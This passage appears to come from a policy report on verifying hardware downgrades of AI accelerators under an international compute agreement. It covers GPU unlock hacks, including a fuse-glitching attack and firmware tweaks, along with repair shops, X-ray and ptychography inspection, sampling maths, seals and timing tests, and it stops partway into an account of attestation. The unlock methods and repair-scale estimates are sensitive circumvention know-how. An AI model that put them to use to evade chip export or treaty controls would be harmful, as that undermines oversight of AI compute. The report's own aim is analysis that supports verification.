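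In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* described CMP Unlocker, a community software project that restored the GPUs' disabled memory. It increased the memory of the 8-gigabyte version to 64 gigabytes and that of the 10-gigabyte version to 40, but it left many computing blocks disabled and did not change NVLink.

Three months later, a researcher who publishes as Kate changed the fuses themselves. Her electrical attack used a circuit board that cost $8 to $10 (Leong, 2026, *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the board, so the work may have taken less electronics expertise than it would have a few years earlier. TechRadar reports that each card took between one and 48 hours.

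| | As sold | Software unlock | Fuse attack | Retail A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (8 GB version) | 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB on nine cards, 64 GB on one | 80 GB |
| Working blocks | 70 | Many still disabled | 120 to 126 | 108 |
| PCI Express | First generation | Up to second generation | Fourth generation, with further rework | Fourth generation |
| NVLink | Disabled | Disabled | Incomplete | 600 GB/s |

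The extra blocks made the card about 18 percent faster than an A100 in one 16-bit test, but that test didn't use the tensor cores, so it is little guide to training performance. Press accounts differ on how complete the restoration was. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* describes Kate's best card as working with all its features. TechRadar says that NVLink needs further physical changes to the board, which she has not finished, and that she has not tested the memory's error correction, which is important in long training runs. TechRadar's account is more specific, so NVLink is probably still disabled.

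Kate's main finding is that blowing additional fuses on the A100's die can remove restrictions as well as add them. Fuses are supposed to be safer than firmware because nobody can unblow them, but in a secure design, blowing more fuses could only limit the chip further. NVIDIA can do little about cards it has already sold, since the flaw is in the silicon. An agreement therefore shouldn't rely on fuses to downgrade A100s, and before relying on them for any other chip, the parties would need to see how its fuses work. It is not publicly known whether the H100 has the same weakness.

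At Kate's speeds, a thousand copies of her equipment, with about $10,000 worth of circuit boards, would take between four days and seven months to unlock 100,000 cards. This estimate excludes breakages and the time needed to remove the cards from their servers and put them back. Her changes are permanent, so a mistake can ruin a card. All ten of her cards seem to have survived, but a method that ruined a quarter of all cards would still have about a 6 percent chance of ten successes in a row.

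### Half-speed arithmetic, blocked links and spare cores

Modders soon applied Pry's discovery to other products. NVIDIA runs one kind of 16-bit matrix arithmetic at half speed on its GeForce graphics cards but not on comparable professional models. By October 2026, modders had built on the same flaw to lift this limit on cards from three generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*. The lead developer of one project said his software "just flips the 2 bits" required. As with the mining limiter, NVIDIA had made the job easier, this time by publishing a test version of its firmware that the modders could study.

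Removing the limit doubled the peak rate of an RTX 4090 from 166 to 332 trillion operations per second. Practical gains were smaller: one owner measured 12 to 34 percent on large matrix multiplications. On the previous generation of cards, language models processed prompts 14 to 36 percent faster but generated text at about the same speed. This fits the earlier roofline estimate for a cap on arithmetic speed.

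In 2024, the American company tiny corp undid a limit on links between GPUs. It released a modified driver that let RTX 4090s exchange data directly over PCI Express, which NVIDIA's own driver didn't allow. The hardware already supported this function, so software could unblock it, but the driver could not add NVLink because the RTX 4090 lacks the circuits for it.

The practice is older than AI accelerators. Around 2009, AMD sold some Phenom II and Athlon II processors with one or more cores disabled, and many buyers switched them back on for free with a motherboard setting. Some of those cores were faulty, and the computer then crashed or gave wrong results. Faulty units limit reversal on newer chips too. Kate had to leave the defective blocks on her cards disabled, and one card in ten had 16 gigabytes of memory she could not use. An agreement's limits would last longer if the disabled units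 were faulty, but a chip in service has few faulty units that aren't already disabled.

### Limits that held

Reports of failure are rarer, because someone who spends a month on a locked card and gets nowhere has little to publish. A few limits have nevertheless survived attacks that removed others on the same or similar hardware:

- NVLink on the CMP 170HX does not fully work after either unlock.
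- In July 2026 the unlocked cards still performed 8-bit integer arithmetic at about a quarter of their 16-bit speed. An A100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.
- One version of the RTX 3080 Ti, made for computer manufacturers, stayed at half speed when the October unlock worked on its relatives.
- NiceHash's May 2022 software recovered only 90 percent of the hash rate on the last two models with the mining limiter.

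The October developer also considers Hopper and Blackwell, the generations that include the H100 and B200, outside the scope of his approach. That is a weaker result than a failed attack. It means that his method doesn't extend to those chips, but someone may still find one that does. The A800, H800 and H20 belong on the list only tentatively, because someone may have unlocked them and kept it secret.

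How long a limit lasted is also a poor guide to its strength. The CMP 170HX's limits held for about five years, but for much of that time it was an unwanted mining card, selling for as little as $250 before the software unlock. When memory became scarce and expensive, the hidden HBM gave people a good reason to examine the card closely, and they defeated both the firmware limits and the fuses within about five months of Pry's paper.

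Almost all of these cases involve consumer or mining cards, whose limits NVIDIA had only commercial reasons to protect. NVIDIA only needed most gamers and miners to buy the product intended for them, whereas the designers of a treaty could insist on stronger protection. The attackers were hobbyists, independent researchers and a mining-software company, often with only a few cards they could risk breaking. A state could assign hundreds of engineers to one type of chip, ruin thousands of samples and try to steal the manufacturer's signing keys. These cases therefore show roughly the least that a determined government could do against similar protection, but not how long a purpose-built limit would last.

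### Repair shops in China

Reversing a physical downgrade takes workshops as well as knowledge, and China already has repair workshops. Reuters found a repair trade there for NVIDIA accelerators that the United States had barred from sale in China (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Two firms in Shenzhen said about a dozen companies offered the service. They mostly repaired H100s, along with A100s and other chips.

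| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Previous business | Repairing graphics cards for 15 years | Renting out accelerators |
| Started on AI chips | Late 2024 | 2025 |
| Claimed capacity | Up to 500 a month | Up to 200 a month |
| Price per repair | 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) | About 10 percent of the original price |

The firms spoke anonymously, and the capacities are their own claims. An NVIDIA spokesperson called using restricted products without the company's support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the firms' customers evidently thought it was workable. The first firm tested repaired chips in a room that could hold 256 servers, under conditions like those in a data centre.

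How fast these businesses grew may matter more than their size. The first firm went from repairing gaming cards to handling up to 500 AI chips a month in well under a year, without NVIDIA's help and apparently without the backing of a government programme. If a commercial shop could make that change so quickly, a state could probably train many more firms to do the same.

The July 2025 figures still seem to be the latest count of the shops as of late 2026. Demand for repairs has probably not fallen since then. Industry sources told Reuters that a heavily used chip lasts two to five years before it needs repair, and any A100 that reached China before the September 2022 ban is now more than four years old. NVIDIA's decision in November 2026 to stop shipping H200s gives owners another reason to keep old chips running.

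### Graphics cards with double the memory

Chinese workshops also rebuild consumer graphics cards to hold more memory than NVIDIA gave them. They have doubled the memory of the RTX 2080 Ti from 11 to 22 gigabytes, the RTX 3080 from 10 to 20 and the RTX 4090 from 24 to 48. For the 4090, a workshop typically moves the packaged processor to a new circuit board with room for twice as many memory chips. This is harder than replacing a fan or a failed power component, and sellers have offered the rebuilt cards as ordinary products.

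No reliable count of these cards exists, but they were common enough in October 2026 for Tom's Hardware to list test results from several of them. Owners of 22-gigabyte RTX 2080 Tis had also lifted NVIDIA's limit on matrix arithmetic, which raised one card's performance by 36 to 64 percent, depending on the size of the matrices. These cards have therefore been altered twice, once with a soldering station and once in software, and different people can do the two jobs. An owner facing a combined downgrade, such as missing memory and disabled computing blocks, could divide the work the same way.

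### Restoring 100,000 chips

The known repair capacity is small compared with the number of chips an agreement would cover. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* estimates 72,000 repairs a year by assuming that all twelve firms match the largest one. That is an upper bound, since the only other firm with a known figure handles less than half as many repairs as the largest. The table applies several assumptions to a stock of 100,000 downgraded accelerators, treating each reversal as one repair.

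| Capacity | Chips per month | Time for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| The two firms Reuters interviewed | 700 | 12 years |
| Twelve firms, at the average of those two | 4,200 | 2 years |
| Twelve firms, all as large as the first | 6,000 | 17 months |
| The same twelve, doubling capacity after six months | 6,000, then 12,000 | 11 months |
| A state programme ten times as large as the twelve | 60,000 | 7 weeks |

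At the first firm's prices, the whole job would cost $140 million to $280 million. The chips would have cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, so the cost would hardly deter a government that wanted them back. Expanding tenfold would take the equivalent of 120 firms the size of the first, a large programme but still modest for a country that assembles much of the world's electronics.

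A uniform downgrade might also be quicker to reverse than a typical fault is to repair. A repairer first has to find the fault, which may differ from chip to chip. Workers undoing the same alteration 100,000 times would already know what to fix and could work as an assembly line. But they would need 100,000 sets of the same parts, whereas a repair shop can often salvage parts from machines that are beyond repair.

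Training could start long before all 100,000 chips were restored, so the breakout time is shorter than the time needed to restore them all. DeepSeek, using 2,048 H800s, took about 15 days to pass the amount of computing at which MIRI's draft bans training. Twelve firms of the larger size could restore that many chips in about ten days, and the two firms Reuters interviewed could do it in three months. Inspectors relying on slow repairs would therefore have to notice the work within its first few weeks. This calculation assumes that the owner also has working servers and a fast network for the restored chips.

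An agreement that leaves downgraded chips in service would help keep these skills alive. The chips would still wear out, so owners would need repair shops with trained staff, test equipment and spare parts. Most of that could be legal until the government decided to leave the agreement. Destroying the chips would remove the hardware and much of the reason to maintain a repair trade.

### What those skills could restore

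Much of what the shops already do would also help undo downgrades made outside the accelerator's package. Reuters reports that they do software testing, repair fans, work on circuit boards, diagnose and repair memory faults, and replace broken parts. A shop with those skills could probably replace damaged connectors, fit a new board under a set of H100s and check that the result runs reliably. Restoring the links in a rack would be easier still if the parts were available, because it mostly involves exchanging whole parts.

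The difficult step in unlocking firmware or fuses is finding the flaw, which took skilled researchers an unknown amount of time. Anyone can then install a program, and a repair shop could learn a method like Kate's more easily than invent it. A government might therefore need only a small research team to support many ordinary technicians, and the team could finish its work before the country left the agreement.

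The repair shops' experience doesn't extend to replacing HBM, because the stacks are inside the package, not on the circuit board. Reuters mentions repairs to memory faults but doesn't report that either firm replaces HBM stacks, and the reported recovery of HBM2E in China only involved removing stacks. A state would need equipment much closer to a packaging plant's to attach them to another accelerator. The repair shops could still remove the accelerators from their servers beforehand and test them afterwards.

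## Physical inspection of modified chips and boards

An inspector can confirm that a switch tray is missing by looking at the rack, and that a memory stack is missing with a short X-ray scan. A blown fuse is too small for either method to detect, and a firmware setting does not show up on an X-ray. Physical inspection can therefore confirm the removal of large parts fairly well, but using it to check limits on the die is slow and will probably destroy the chip.

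### Racks and boards

An NVL72 rack holds its nine switch trays in slots, so inspectors can count and photograph the empty slots. The cable spine takes longer to check because it is behind the trays. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that nuclear inspectors rely heavily on similarly simple methods, such as counting items, measuring them with tape measures and tipping cans of nuclear material to judge their weight.

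Drill holes through a circuit board are easy to see, but damage to its inner layers is not. X-ray computed tomography can show those layers by combining images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. Slides from a talk to the engineering society IEEE (2024) show scans of an intact board measuring 50 by 100 millimetres, at resolutions of 8, 4 and 0.5 micrometres. An HGX board with eight accelerators is many times larger, so inspectors would probably scan only the places where the wiring is supposed to have been cut.

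A continuity test is a cheaper way to check whether a wire is broken. The inspector takes an accelerator out of its socket, touches a probe to each end of the wire and checks whether current flows. But fast links often contain small capacitors that block steady current, so an intact link may look broken. A better instrument sends a short pulse down the wire and times the echo. Signals travel about 15 centimetres per nanosecond in a circuit board, so a pulse takes about 2 nanoseconds to reach a break 15 centimetres away and return.

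Testing all 144 NVLinks on an HGX H100 board by hand would be tedious, but a fixture that plugs into the empty sockets could do it quickly. The test covers only the wiring, so it would not show whether fuses on the die had disabled the links.

### Missing memory stacks

On an accelerator without a metal lid, an inspector can take off the cooler and look at the memory positions. But the H100 already has a dummy in one of its six positions, and an owner could claim that a working stack is another dummy. Weighing doesn't help much, because a stack weighs roughly a fifth of a gram and a piece of blank silicon of the same size weighs nearly as much.

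X-rays can distinguish the two, because a working stack has vertical wires running through its layers and thousands of micro-bumps underneath. *Fast and high resolution X-ray nano tomography for failure analysis* (Dreier, Nilsson and Hållstedt, 2025) reports a 30-second scan of an HBM sample, with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 2.6 micrometres across. The equipment maker Comet says in *High-Resolution 3D X-ray Inspection for Advanced Packaging* that such a scan can show missing or misaligned 20-micrometre micro-bumps. A more detailed scan, with 0.6-micrometre voxels, took about 75 minutes.

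These times come from companies that sell X-ray equipment, and they are for a memory sample rather than a complete accelerator. Excillum's *Metrology for hybrid bonds, microbumps and TSVs in advanced packaging* reports imaging a stack from an NVIDIA GV100, an older chip, at a resolution of 150 nanometres. An H100 package is larger than one stack, and any lid would absorb some of the X-rays, so scanning it would probably take longer. The package should still survive, since it doesn't have to be opened.

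Confirming that someone has destroyed a stack in place is harder. If the method broke the joints under the stack, a detailed scan might show the gaps. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest describes engineers using X-ray microscopy to look for this fault, an open connection between an HBM stack and the interposer. If the method burned out circuits inside the stack or the processor, the package could look normal.

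The electronics industry has standard procedures for checking parts that may not match their labels. SAE International's AS6171, a standard for detecting counterfeit parts, includes visual inspection, X-ray imaging, opening the package and electrical tests. Laboratories often compare a suspect part with a genuine one. Inspectors could likewise compare a modified accelerator with a reference unit that technicians had altered while both governments watched. But counterfeit testing mostly targets dishonest resellers, and a state could make fakes that are much harder to detect.

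### Imaging the circuits on a die

The die's smallest wires and transistors are far too fine for these scanners to resolve. Until recently, engineers could see them only by grinding away the chip layer by layer and photographing each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip.

X-ray ptychography images a chip without removing its layers. No lens can focus X-rays finely enough to show such small structures directly, so researchers move the sample through the beam in small steps, with each illuminated spot overlapping the last. A detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step, and software calculates what structure could have produced all the patterns. Repeating this at many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

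In 2024, a team at a Swiss research centre reported in *Nature* that it had imaged a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the previous best was 15 nanometres. The X-ray beam was wobbling slightly, so the team replaced each long exposure with many short ones, which software could sort by the beam's position before adding them together. The sample was less than 5 micrometres across and had been cut from the chip with an ion beam.

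Another version of the method works on flat samples without cutting out a piece. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes how researchers mounted a whole chip at an angle to the beam, made an overview image and then zoomed in on a small area. Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, explain that the tilt is necessary because the X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres. They also describe a test that resembles a treaty inspection, in which the team put a small flaw in a copy of the chip's design file and immediately found the difference by comparing the file with the X-ray image.

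The next table compares these results with a newer one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes the NIST instrument, which is built around an electron microscope and so needs no particle accelerator. The scanning time for the 4-nanometre image comes from Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). The last column is a judgement about an AI accelerator that received the same treatment.

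| Scan | Detail | Area or volume | Time | Would an accelerator still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM overview | 2.6 µm voxels | HBM sample | 30 seconds | Probably |
| HBM detail | 0.6 µm voxels | Selected region | About 75 minutes | Probably |
| US laboratory instrument, 2026 | 75–80 nm | 1,200 cubic µm | Just over 10 hours | No |
| Swiss flat-sample overview | 500 nm | 0.3 mm square | 30 hours | Very doubtful |
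| Swiss flat-sample detail | 19 nm | 40 µm across | 60 hours | Very doubtful |
| Swiss record, 2024 | 4 nm | Piece under 5 µm across | 40 hours | No |

Preparing a chip for X-ray imaging can ruin it, although researchers call the method non-destructive because the X-rays leave the structure in place. Fonseca and colleagues thinned their chip to six circuit layers and 8.6 micrometres of silicon, then coated it with platinum. *BeST* (2026) describes imaging a commercial microcontroller at a large X-ray source in Hamburg, also after thinning the chip from the back. An H100's die would have to be removed from its package and probably thinned too. The X-rays themselves can also do some damage.

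Scanning a whole die is out of the question for now. The detailed Swiss scan covered a circle of about 0.00126 square millimetres. At that speed, the H100's 814-square-millimetre die would take:

814 ÷ 0.00126 × 60 hours = 39 million hours

That is more than 4,000 years, and even the 500-nanometre overview would take about 31 years. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the 4-nanometre method, acknowledges that such imaging is too slow for large-scale chip inspection. It proposes using the regular layout of chips to collect less data, which would also reduce the radiation dose.

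Brighter X-ray sources should make scans much faster. The trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis predicted that an upgrade of the Swiss source would provide about 40 times as much usable X-ray light, which Physics Today reported could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour. Levi and Aeppli think further improvements could eventually bring the gain to 10,000-fold. Even if all of that went into speed, a detailed scan of an H100's die would take more than five months. The laboratory instrument has also improved quickly. Fonseca and colleagues needed about 240 hours to scan the same region with their old detector, and they calculate that the new one would have taken less than two. But their chip's wires were 160 nanometres wide, much wider than the finest ones in an H100.

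### Why fuses and firmware are harder to see

An inspector looking for fuses doesn't need to scan the whole die, but does need to know where the fuses are, what an unblown one looks like and what each one controls. In practice, the inspector would have to get this from the manufacturer. The physical change can also be tiny. Some fuses are thin strips that a current breaks. In others, called antifuses, a voltage creates a conducting path through an insulating layer only a few nanometres thick. Even an image with 4-nanometre resolution might not show that path clearly.

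Finding a blown fuse wouldn't prove that a chip is still downgraded. Kate's attack on the CMP 170HX worked by blowing more fuses, so a die with many blown fuses may be more capable than one with few. Inspectors would have to compare the whole pattern with a reference and know how the chip's circuits interpret it.

Firmware changes are even harder to inspect physically. Flash memory commonly stores each bit as a small electric charge, so changing a bit doesn't move any metal or silicon that would show up in an X-ray image. The inspector has to read the setting electrically, which is more a test of a working chip than an inspection of its parts.

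Destroying a sample of chips may be the best way to check fuses. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), which deals with secure processors, suggests combining destructive imaging with a "cut-and-choose" protocol. The owner presents a batch, the inspectors choose some at random to take apart, and the results provide evidence about the rest. Taking apart 299 H100s from a stock of 100,000 would destroy 0.3 percent of the stock, at a cost of about $9 million at 2025 prices. Physically removing memory might ruin far more chips by accident.

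### How many chips to check

The number 299 comes from a simple calculation. Suppose an owner has secretly left a fraction *f* of the stock intact. The chance that *n* random checks all miss those chips is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are still intact, inspectors need to check 299 chips at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one intact chip. If 0.1 percent are intact, they need to check 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance is about 3 divided by the fraction of chips that are intact.

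The size of the stock barely affects these figures, but it does determine how many chips a given fraction represents. One percent of a million chips is 10,000, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. An agreement should therefore start from the number of intact chips that would be dangerous. The table uses 2,048, the size of DeepSeek's cluster.

| Declared chips | Share that 2,048 represents | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
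|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2% | 145 |
| 1 million | 0.2% | About 1,460 |
| 15.7 million | 0.013% | About 23,000 |

The largest stock consists of the chips that Epoch AI could trace to their owners. Checking 23,000 of them by eye or with a 30-second scan would be a large but manageable job. Scanning each one for 75 minutes would take a hundred machines about 12 days of continuous use, not counting the work of removing and reinstalling the accelerators.

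The calculation assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from the whole stock. If the owner knows which building they will visit, the owner can keep the intact chips elsewhere. In Baker's scheme, inspectors name chips by their identifiers, often at short notice, and the operator gives them access to those chips. A random sample from a large country would be spread over many sites, so even 299 checks might require dozens of visits. Visiting only a few sites would be cheaper, but the calculation would no longer hold.

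The calculation also assumes a perfect test. If the test recognises only 80 percent of intact chips, inspectors need 373 checks instead of 299. If it cannot detect the owner's method, more checks will not help. If the test wrongly flags one in every thousand compliant chips, a sample of 3,000 would produce about three accusations against an honest owner, so the parties would need a slower and more reliable second test.

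Inspectors who sample chips from the register also cannot detect chips that are missing from it. Baker found that the original nuclear inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to sites that inspectors were visiting.

### Seals, cameras and return visits

An inspection establishes a chip's condition on one day. With a visit once a year, an owner could restore 2,048 chips, train for the 15 days needed to pass the threshold in MIRI's draft, and disable the chips again before the inspectors returned. Baker includes the number of rounds per year in his formula:

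checks per year = F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

*F* is the number of rounds, *p* is the desired chance of detection, *M* is the number of chips needed for a serious violation and *N* is the size of the stock. If 1 percent of the chips are intact, a 95 percent chance of detection every two weeks would take about 7,800 checks a year. If the violation continues, smaller rounds can reach the same chance over time. About 150 checks give a 78 percent chance of detection, and a second round of the same size raises the combined chance to 95 percent.

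Tamper-indicating seals can reduce the number of visits. Inspectors could put one across the screws that hold an accelerator in its socket, or across a plate covering an empty tray slot. On the next visit, an unbroken seal would be evidence that nobody had opened that part. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, relies heavily on such seals. According to Baker, it verified 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020.

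Seals can reveal attempts to restore cut wiring or missing parts, but they do little to protect limits on the die. The software that unlocked the CMP 170HX's memory needed no change to the hardware, so a seal on the card would have stayed intact. Inspectors would also need to attend each repair, or have the owner film it and set the failed part aside.

Serial numbers would let inspectors track accelerators between visits. The register would list each accelerator's number, location and alteration, and inspectors would look for chips that were missing, duplicated or in the wrong place. But a printed number is easy to copy onto another accelerator. Baker recommends features that are difficult to counterfeit quickly, as the IAEA does with its own seals. The pattern of tiny voids in an accelerator's solder joints might be such a feature, since inspectors could compare a second scan with the first,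 but heat and wear could change the pattern.

Cameras can monitor the chips between inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes them mainly to ensure that declared chips stay in their data centres, and says that counting and filming could begin immediately, without new hardware. Cameras could also record someone opening a server. Baker's third safeguard against tampering is human sources. Restoring thousands of chips by hand takes many workers, any of whom might talk to an inspector. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing employees regularly, in case their employer prevents them from making contact themselves.

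The burden of inspection seems tolerable. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. At that rate, the owner of 100,000 chips would lose less than 0.1 percent of the chips' annual running time to 299 checks a year. Even for a hypothetical world stock of 2.5 billion AI chips, Baker calculates that inspectors would need 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. For comparison, he puts the IAEA's current work at about 140,000 items a year, plus the seals. He stresses that these calculations are rough, and they assume that inspectors have a practical test for each chip.

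### Keeping design secrets

Inspection could expose the data centre operator's models and data, as well as the chipmaker's design. The operator and the chipmaker are often different companies. Switching off a server clears its HBM, but its drives may still contain model weights. The chip's design is harder to protect because the imaging that could reveal a fuse could also reveal how to copy the circuits around it. Levi and Aeppli present exposing trade secrets as one of the method's capabilities.

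Arms-control negotiators dealt with similar worries through managed access, which lets inspectors confirm an agreed fact while revealing as little else as possible. Baker describes how American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under New START. The host opened the front of the missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Hosts also escorted inspectors and checked their equipment. At some sites, monitors watched the perimeter and never went inside.

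For an accelerator, the cover could be a metal plate that exposes only the memory positions to the X-rays. Low resolution also hides design details, since a scan with 2.6-micrometre voxels can show whether a stack has its micro-bumps but not wires a few tens of nanometres wide. The scanner could also display only whether the package matched a reference, without saving the image. Each side would then worry that the other had tampered with the scanner, so inspectors could test it before each round of inspections on two known accelerators, one intact and one downgraded.

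Nuclear experience suggests that states will accept a good deal of access on these terms. Baker cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of anyone disclosing confidential inspection information since 1970, although the agency was reporting on its own record. He still considers secure, private methods for inspecting AI hardware one of the two main things governments need to prepare, because nobody has a finished system.

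Fuses leave the least room for compromise between verification and secrecy. The chipmaker would have to tell inspectors where the fuses are and let a laboratory image them at very high resolution. If the fuses all fitted in a circle 40 micrometres across, the image would show only about one part in 650,000 of an H100's die, but an owner would most want to study that part before trying to undo the downgrade.

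## Performance tests and attestation

A performance test can show that a chip reaches a certain speed, but not that it can't run faster, which is what an inspector checking a downgrade needs to know. Suppose an owner declares that an H100 has been permanently limited to half speed. If the chip runs at full speed in a test, the inspector has found a violation. If it runs at half speed, the limit may be permanent, or the owner may have temporarily lowered the clock speed of an intact chip.

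*CANN Bench* (2026), a set of tests for programs on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, calculates the shortest time in which the hardware could finish each task. A faster result means that either the calculation or the timing is wrong. An inspector could check a declared downgrade in a similar way. A single result faster than the downgraded chip should allow would disprove the declaration, though slow results wouldn't be enough to confirm it.

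Reading the chip's settings from its own software cannot replace a performance test. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn that anyone with administrator access to the server can reset, forge or suppress the usage counters on current GPUs, including the H100.

### What each test measures

The table gives theoretical results for an intact H100 and for one that has lost half its computing blocks, three of its five memory stacks and its NVLinks. The last column shows what could raise the result after the inspectors have left.

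| Test | Intact H100 | Downgraded H100 | What could restore the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix throughput at 16 bits | 989 trillion operations/s | About 495 trillion operations/s | A way around the fuses or firmware |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 32 GB | New memory stacks |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 1.34 TB/s | New memory stacks |
| Bandwidth to other chips, both directions | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s over PCI Express | New parts, or only a changed setting |

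Each test has to push one part of the chip to its limit. Moving data was the main bottleneck in 63 percent of the 1,060 tasks in *CANN Bench*, and matrix arithmetic in only 11 percent, so an inspector who ran a typical mixture would mostly measure memory speed. Multiplying very large matrices tests arithmetic instead. Monfared and colleagues multiply matrices of 32,768 by 32,768 numbers, which takes about 70 trillion operations, or 71 milliseconds at an H100's peak rate. A chip with only half its blocks working would need at least 142 milliseconds.

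To measure capacity, the inspector fills the memory with random data, which the owner can't compress, and times how long the chip takes to read it. An intact H100 would read 70 gigabytes in about 21 milliseconds. The downgraded chip would have to keep 38 of those gigabytes in the server's ordinary memory and fetch them over PCI Express, which takes about 0.6 seconds. A bandwidth test needs far more data than the 50 megabytes that fit in the chip's cache, because otherwise it measures the cache's speed instead of the memory's.

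A poorly tuned test program could miss most of a chip's speed. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-tuned code for an A100 ran about 230 percent faster than the same code from NVIDIA's assembler at its highest optimisation setting. Newer chips are harder to tune for. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes driving two Blackwell graphics cards to their documented limits of bandwidth, power and memory, but notes that no detailed public model of Blackwell's timing exists. Inspectors would probably need the manufacturer's help, or an intact chip of the same type to check that their program reaches full speed.

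### Testing on the inspectors' own equipment

Inspectors could unscrew an H100 module and test it in a server they brought. This would remove most of the easy ways to make an intact chip look slow.

Inspectors who use their own power supply and cooling can make sure that a chip is not slow only because it is hot or short of power. Restricting a chip's power is a weak way to cap its speed, because the plug-in H100 runs at about three-quarters of the server version's speed on half the power.

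Loading reference firmware removes any slowdown the owner has hidden in the settings. If the chip still reaches only half speed, the limit is probably in the hardware. If the owner declares a firmware cap, inspectors need to test the chip both with the cap and without it. The second test will normally show that the chip is intact, and inspectors can use the result to see how much capability the owner would regain by removing the cap.

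The inspectors' server would also have working NVSwitch chips, so if a module's links don't work there, the fault is in the module. In the owner's rack, somebody might have switched the links off. Inspectors should time everything with their own clock, since the owner could alter the server's.

An eight-chip server could test a sample of 299 accelerators in 38 batches. If fitting, testing and removing each batch took three hours, the job would take about five days.

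Even with reference firmware, a state could prepare a chip that detects the test and slows down. It would have to alter the hardware or obtain the manufacturer's signing keys, which would be easier for a government whose own companies design the chips than for one that bought them abroad. The United States and China would therefore probably not trust the same test equally.

A capacity test combined with a scan of the package can support a claim that a downgrade will last, because software can't restore a missing memory stack. A speed cap is weaker, since the owner can lift it once the inspectors leave. Inspectors could learn more about limits on the die by trying to lift them on a random sample of chips, using every method known to have worked on similar ones. Success would show that the downgrade was inadequate, but failure would be weaker evidence that it was adequate, because the owner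 may know of a flaw that the inspectors don't.

### Checking a chip by timing

SAGE, which Ivanov and colleagues built for the A100, was an early attempt to verify GPU programs without special security hardware. A trusted program on the server's main processor sends the GPU a random challenge. Starting from that challenge, the GPU calculates a checksum of the checking program's own code. If someone has changed the code, the checksum will be wrong unless the altered program does extra work to conceal the change, which takes time.

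The program occupies all 108 of the A100's computing blocks, so nothing else can run beside it. It took 0.4941 seconds on average. Adding one do-nothing instruction to a 428-instruction loop raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, above the alarm threshold of 0.4964. About 0.5 percent of runs of the unmodified program would also exceed the threshold, in which case the check starts again. Timing can therefore reveal a change in speed of less than 1 percent, far smaller than any useful downgrade.

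A stronger version, in which the program rewrites its own instructions as it runs, reached only 75 percent of the chip's peak speed. The unused speed gave an attacker more room to hide. Another variant recovered the lost speed, but the trusted processor needed 39 minutes to check the answer on one of the test machines.

SAGE could not verify a downgrade because it assumes the verifier already knows the chip's exact configuration, including its number of cores and clock speed. Suppose an owner declares that an A100 has 54 working blocks when all 108 still work. The checking program would fill 54 of them, and the owner could use the other 54 to forge the result within the allowed time. Ivanov and colleagues also assume that the GPU's hardware is trustworthy and that nobody physically attacks the chip, but a treaty inspector could not safely assume either.

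The newer tests by Monfared and colleagues assume that neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy. They use hash puzzles, long calculations that the chip can't split into parallel parts, large matrix multiplications and a memory test. A chip passes the speed tests if:

average time per round ≤ 1 ÷ minimum rate

The tests by Monfared and colleagues check that a chip is fast enough. Checking instead that a chip is slow enough would not verify a downgrade, because the owner of a fast chip can return answers late. The safeguards also target owners who exaggerate a chip's speed, for example by sending the work to a faster machine. The researchers have not yet measured how often their tests would give a wrong result.

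Their memory test nevertheless suggests a way around the lower-bound problem. It stores 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's memory and asks for a calculation on the data at random moments, up to two minutes apart. If the owner has moved the data to the server's memory, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. A timely answer therefore shows that at least 60 gigabytes are occupied. If a physical check has established that the chip has 80 gigabytes in total, the owner can use at most:

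80 GB − 60 GB = 20 GB

The inspector has turned a test of minimum memory into a limit on usable memory by filling the memory instead of removing it. Monfared and colleagues did not propose this as a downgrade, and it would work only at a monitored site, because the limit ends as soon as the owner stops answering the inspector. It also does not reduce memory bandwidth. But it needs no new hardware and uses little extra power. Occupying the tensor cores with constant puzzles would limit arithmetic in a similar way, but the chip would have to run hard without producing anything useful.

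### How attestation works

Attestation replaces the stopwatch with a signed report from the chip. Ansari, drawing on the RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues, describes the main parts of NVIDIA's scheme for the H100. In general, such a scheme works as follows:

1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
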